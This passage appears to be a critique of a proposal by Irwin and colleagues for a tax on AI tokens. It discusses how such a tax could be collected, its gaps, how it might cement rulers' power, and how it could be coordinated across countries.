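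A token tax would be hard to collect because only the developer sees exactly how many tokens a model uses, including those in hidden reasoning, and it could report too few. Irwin and colleagues propose that the cloud companies that run the models first check the count from outside. If that failed, the government would charge a standard amount based on average use, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model itself. Only inspection would work today, and developers would resist it to protect their secrets. A company that ran an openly available model on its own computers might avoid the tax altogether unless governments tracked advanced chips.

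The token tax would also leave out much of the automation that threatens workers. It would apply only to final consumption because, according to standard economics, taxing what businesses use to make other things distorts production. So a bank that replaced its accountants with AI would apparently pay no token tax on the work the AI does.

Irwin and colleagues argue that governments must pass taxes on AI companies early, before they lose all incentive to do so. They compare the danger to the resource curse, though they wrongly claim that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The argument is more persuasive about the incentive to look after people than about the incentive to tax. A ruler who no longer needs workers still wants money and would have good reason to tax AI companies, but would lose a reason to spend the money on anyone else.

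A token tax on its own could weaken people's position, because it would provide income that needs little work from the population. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model, that kind of income makes it easier for rulers to cut freedoms. The tax would protect people only if something tied the revenue to them, such as a right to a fixed share of it. That right is the part worth passing early, while voters can still insist on it.

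Smaller countries may not be free to choose. Irwin and colleagues point out that the United States threatened tariffs against European countries that taxed its digital companies, and they suggest that countries act together. A group the size of the EU would be harder to intimidate. Membership would also give each government an outside reason to keep the tax, though not to share the proceeds.

To avoid discouraging innovation, they suggest that governments could phase the tax in once AI companies' profits reach transformative levels. Under that plan, parliament would pass the law early, but the companies would start paying only after they had become far richer and voters perhaps weaker, when repeal would be easiest. A small tax that funded a payment to every resident from the first year would raise less money at the start, but it would give millions of people a reason to defend the tax while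 they still had the leverage to do so.
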